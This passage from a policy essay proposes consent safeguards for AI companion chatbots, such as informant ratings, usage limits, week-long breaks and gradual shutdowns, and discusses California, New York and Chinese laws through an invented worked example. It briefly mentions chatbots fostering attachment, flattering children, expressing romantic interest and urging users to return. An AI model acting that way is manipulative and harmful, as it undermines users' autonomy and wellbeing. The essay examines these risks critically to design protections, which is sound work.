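This would cost the company little but could be hard on users. Lonely people, who are likely to want a companion chatbot, may have nobody to nominate. The man could hardly choose the wife he is divorcing, and his daughter is one of the subjects he discusses. A controlling partner might rate any sign of independence as a change for the worse. Users therefore need to be able to replace their informant. But someone could then keep replacing informants until one approved, so whoever runs the check should keep a record of the replacements.

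Companies already have to involve people other than the user in some emergencies. Adam's Law requires them to give third parties a way to report incidents that put a child at risk. In China, providers must collect details of a guardian or emergency contact and get in touch with that person if the user's life is in danger, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). These channels would not help a husband whose only concern is that his wife seems colder than she used to be.

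### Limits on warmth and time

Doctors start many drugs at a low dose, and a company could similarly limit a chatbot's warmth, its memory of past conversations and the time people spend with it. Lawmakers prefer to limit time, which is easy to measure. Under Adam's Law, children will by default get one hour per session and two hours a day, with memory and push notifications off. China's rules require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. According to Latham & Watkins, this requirement covers users who show signs of dependence, while Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) says it applies to everyone.

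But people can change in much less time than that. Kirk's participants talked to their chatbots for at most 200 minutes in total, which a child could do in two days without breaking California's limits. The limits would curb heavy use, but they would not have prevented the attachment those adults developed.

Limits on warmth are also hard to set. Attachment in the same trial peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so a company would have to test each level it offered. Users can also get around limits. California's two-hour daily cap applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a child who reaches it can open a rival's app.

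### A week off, then a new decision

A user could go a week without the chatbot, so that it isn't talking to her while she decides whether to keep using it. This is a weaker test than switching off a DBS patient's stimulator. At the end of the week, a page outside the app could show her what she wrote at the start and ask whether she wants to continue. If she didn't answer, the companion features would stay off.

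She might find a week without the chatbot unpleasant, and someone who also uses it for work would lose a tool. Suspending only the companion features would be kinder, because she would still have a plain assistant. Missing the chatbot wouldn't prove that she depended on it, since people also miss good friends. Asking what she did with the free evenings would help in judging that.

A company would be tempted to schedule the break for when she is on holiday anyway, or to have the companion tell her that it looks forward to her return. It could also count a tap on "welcome back" as a decision. A regulator would have to ban messages from the companion during the break and forbid the company to write the final question in the companion's voice.

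### A planned way to stop

Patients taper off SSRIs, and ethicists want trials of deep brain stimulation (DBS) to plan for removing the device. Chatbot users similarly need to know how to stop using a chatbot and what will happen if the company withdraws it.

China's rules require AI providers to stop promptly when a user asks to exit, and forbid them to prolong the conversation to keep the user from leaving. Providers must also give notice before ending a service if they can, and let users copy or delete their chat histories. Yet when the rules took effect on 15 July 2026, the two largest AI apps shut down the personas that users had built, after ten days' notice. Just Security reports that some people mourned personas modelled on dead relatives or partners. ByteDance, which runs one of the two apps, pointed its users to a companion app it also owns, so many may have moved their attachment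 elsewhere.

Ten days seems too short for someone who has talked to a companion daily for two years. Before users start, a company could promise them a three-month ending, during which it would gradually reduce the companion's warmth and availability and give users their conversations in a form they can read without the app. Running an old model for longer would cost money. The slow ending must be optional so that it doesn't hold back people who want to leave at once.

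### A worked example

The people and numbers in this example are invented. Ellen has moved to a new town with her partner, Tom, and signs up for a companion chatbot. After reading about its measured effects, she names three traits she would hate to lose: her patience, her interest in her friends and her scepticism. She and Tom separately rate her out of 100 on each. Such ratings had a standard deviation of 12 points among earlier users, and Ellen agrees to count a fall of 12 or more as a meaningful change. She also agrees to stop using the chatbot for a week after three months, and then she and Tom will rate her again.

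People's ratings vary even when nothing has changed. Suppose each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 6 points. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of 6 × √2, or about 8.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single characteristic will appear to fall by 12 points or more about 8% of the time by chance, and at least one of three will do so about 22% of the time. If the rule requires both Ellen and Tom to report such a fall in the same characteristic, and their errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm drops to about 2%. However, the rule will then miss changes that only one of them can see.

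So they agree that the companion features will stop if both ratings cross the threshold, and that someone will look further if only one does. In all three possible results below, Ellen says after her week off that she wants to continue.

| Ellen's rating / Tom's rating | At the start | Consent confirmed | Consent suspended | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 70 / 65 | 72 / 66 | 68 / 64 | 71 / 66 |
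| Interest in friends | 75 / 70 | 70 / 68 | 58 / 52 | 80 / 55 |
| Scepticism | 65 / 70 | 66 / 69 | 63 / 66 | 64 / 68 |

In the first result, nothing has fallen by more than five points. Ellen has had a week to reconsider and still wants the chatbot, so the company can rely on her permission for another three months.

In the second, her interest in her friends has fallen by 17 points by her own rating and 18 by Tom's. The companion features stay off, although she wants them back. As an adult with capacity, she can switch them on again, but only by making a new decision after two weeks, with the ratings in front of her. She would then be accepting a change she had said she would hate. The ratings don't show that the chatbot caused the drop, since her old friends may have stopped calling. The pause is still justified because it does her little harm, and if her interest returns during a longer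 break, she will have some reason to blame the chatbot.

The third result is harder because Ellen thinks her interest in her friends has grown by five points, while Tom thinks it has dropped by 15. Averaging the two would show a fall of only five points and hide the disagreement. Ellen may not have noticed a change, or Tom may resent her new friends. A trained person should ask each of them for examples, such as how often she has phoned her sister's family or gone out. Until then, Ellen could use the plain version. If the examples didn't settle the disagreement, Ellen would decide, because Tom is there to give evidence and she doesn't need his permission.

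### Who should hold the ratings?

The company is a bad choice to hold the ratings, since it would know what each user most fears losing and could profit from that. Tom shouldn't hold them either. Ellen could keep them on her own phone, in an app from another organisation that sends the company only "continue" or "pause". She and Tom should decide in advance whether they will see each other's answers, because he may not be candid if she will read his.

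Regulators would need totals to find out whether a product changes many people for the worse. From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports must not include personal information, and a state office will publish the data. An independent body could collect the number of pauses for each chatbot in the same way. Small totals can still identify people, so the body should publish totals only for large groups.

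### Too many forms

Van Schaik and Renaud (2025), in *A Value-Driven Approach to the Online Consent Conundrum*, note that online consent to data collection was modeled on consent in medicine and research, and that it mostly fails. They quote the legal scholar Daniel Solove's explanation that people don't read privacy policies, don't understand them if they do, often lack the background to make an informed choice, and may choose badly even when they have it.

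Van Schaik and Renaud interviewed 13 unemployed people and then surveyed 102 unemployed and 102 employed people about what they wanted from consent forms. Saving effort mattered most to them, ahead of control, fairness, and avoiding uncertainty or loss. Ellen's protocol would be a lot to ask of people like these. Someone who used ten AI products, each updated four times a year with a five-minute form, would spend over three hours a year on forms and would probably stop reading them within a few months.

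Van Schaik and Renaud also cite three conditions that Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog set for meaningful consent. Requests should be rare, the risks should be vivid and easy to imagine, and people should have a reason to take each request seriously. A company could meet the first condition by asking again only when an update changes the measured effects. Former users' accounts, good and bad, could make the risks vivid. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because refusing usually means doing without the product. People would find it easier to take the request seriously if they could refuse and still get the plain assistant at the same price.

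### Children and people in crisis

A child cannot authorise a lasting change in her own character, and it isn't obvious that her parents can do so for her. Adam's Law sensibly lets parents relax limits on time, memory and notifications, but their consent does not remove other duties, such as taking reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, expressing romantic interest in her or claiming to be conscious. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and even OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

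Other lawmakers also rely mainly on bans. China requires a guardian's consent before children under 14 use a companion service, but forbids virtual partners and relatives for all minors. New York's new law bars 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors from 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Under the original bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), unsafe features would have included a chatbot calling itself "I" or using personal matters a child had told it more than 12 hours earlier.

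All of this depends on knowing which users are children. Companies in California must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), asking users their age would not be enough under draft regulations that will probably set the standard for chatbots used in a web browser. In China, children can get around the checks by registering with an adult's identity or phone number.

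A crisis is the wrong time for a consent process. A person who is thinking of suicide may lack the capacity to weigh a consent form, and an enforced week off from the chatbot could remove the only thing they are talking to. All 12 laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require companies to detect such users and refer them to help. Oregon's law also requires clinical expertise in deciding what the AI does if the person remains suicidal after the referral. Adult users could also decide in advance, while well, whom the company should contact in a crisis. Once the crisis has passed, someone should ask whether they still want this, and the company should not treat anything they agreed to during the crisis as consent to a deeper relationship with the chatbot.

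### Which uses need a full process?

Using AI for spelling correction, translation, coding or single factual questions needs no consent process. These uses probably have little effect on character, people can usually check the answer, and every unnecessary form makes people less likely to read the next one. A bank's customer service chatbot doesn't need a consent process either, unless it is built to befriend people.

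A full process like Ellen's makes sense for an AI companion that remembers its users and is designed to form a relationship with them. It also suits products whose purpose is to change people, such as a coach meant to make them more assertive. Users of those products should name the change they want and the things they want to keep. An AI therapist, where the law allows one, would also need medicine's other protections.

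It is harder to choose a consent practice for general assistants, because they can become confidants without anyone intending it. Eichen and Leong think California's definition of a companion chatbot will cover some of them, since it depends on what a system can do and not on how the company markets it. If every user had to complete the full consent process at the start, the man would have faced questions about his character just to get a letter written, and would very likely have clicked past them. It would be better to ask him when he first turned on long-term memory or a warmer persona, or when his personal conversations passed a set number of hours. By then the chatbot might already have influenced him, so the company should ask for his consent on a separate page, and he should be able to refuse and still get his letters.
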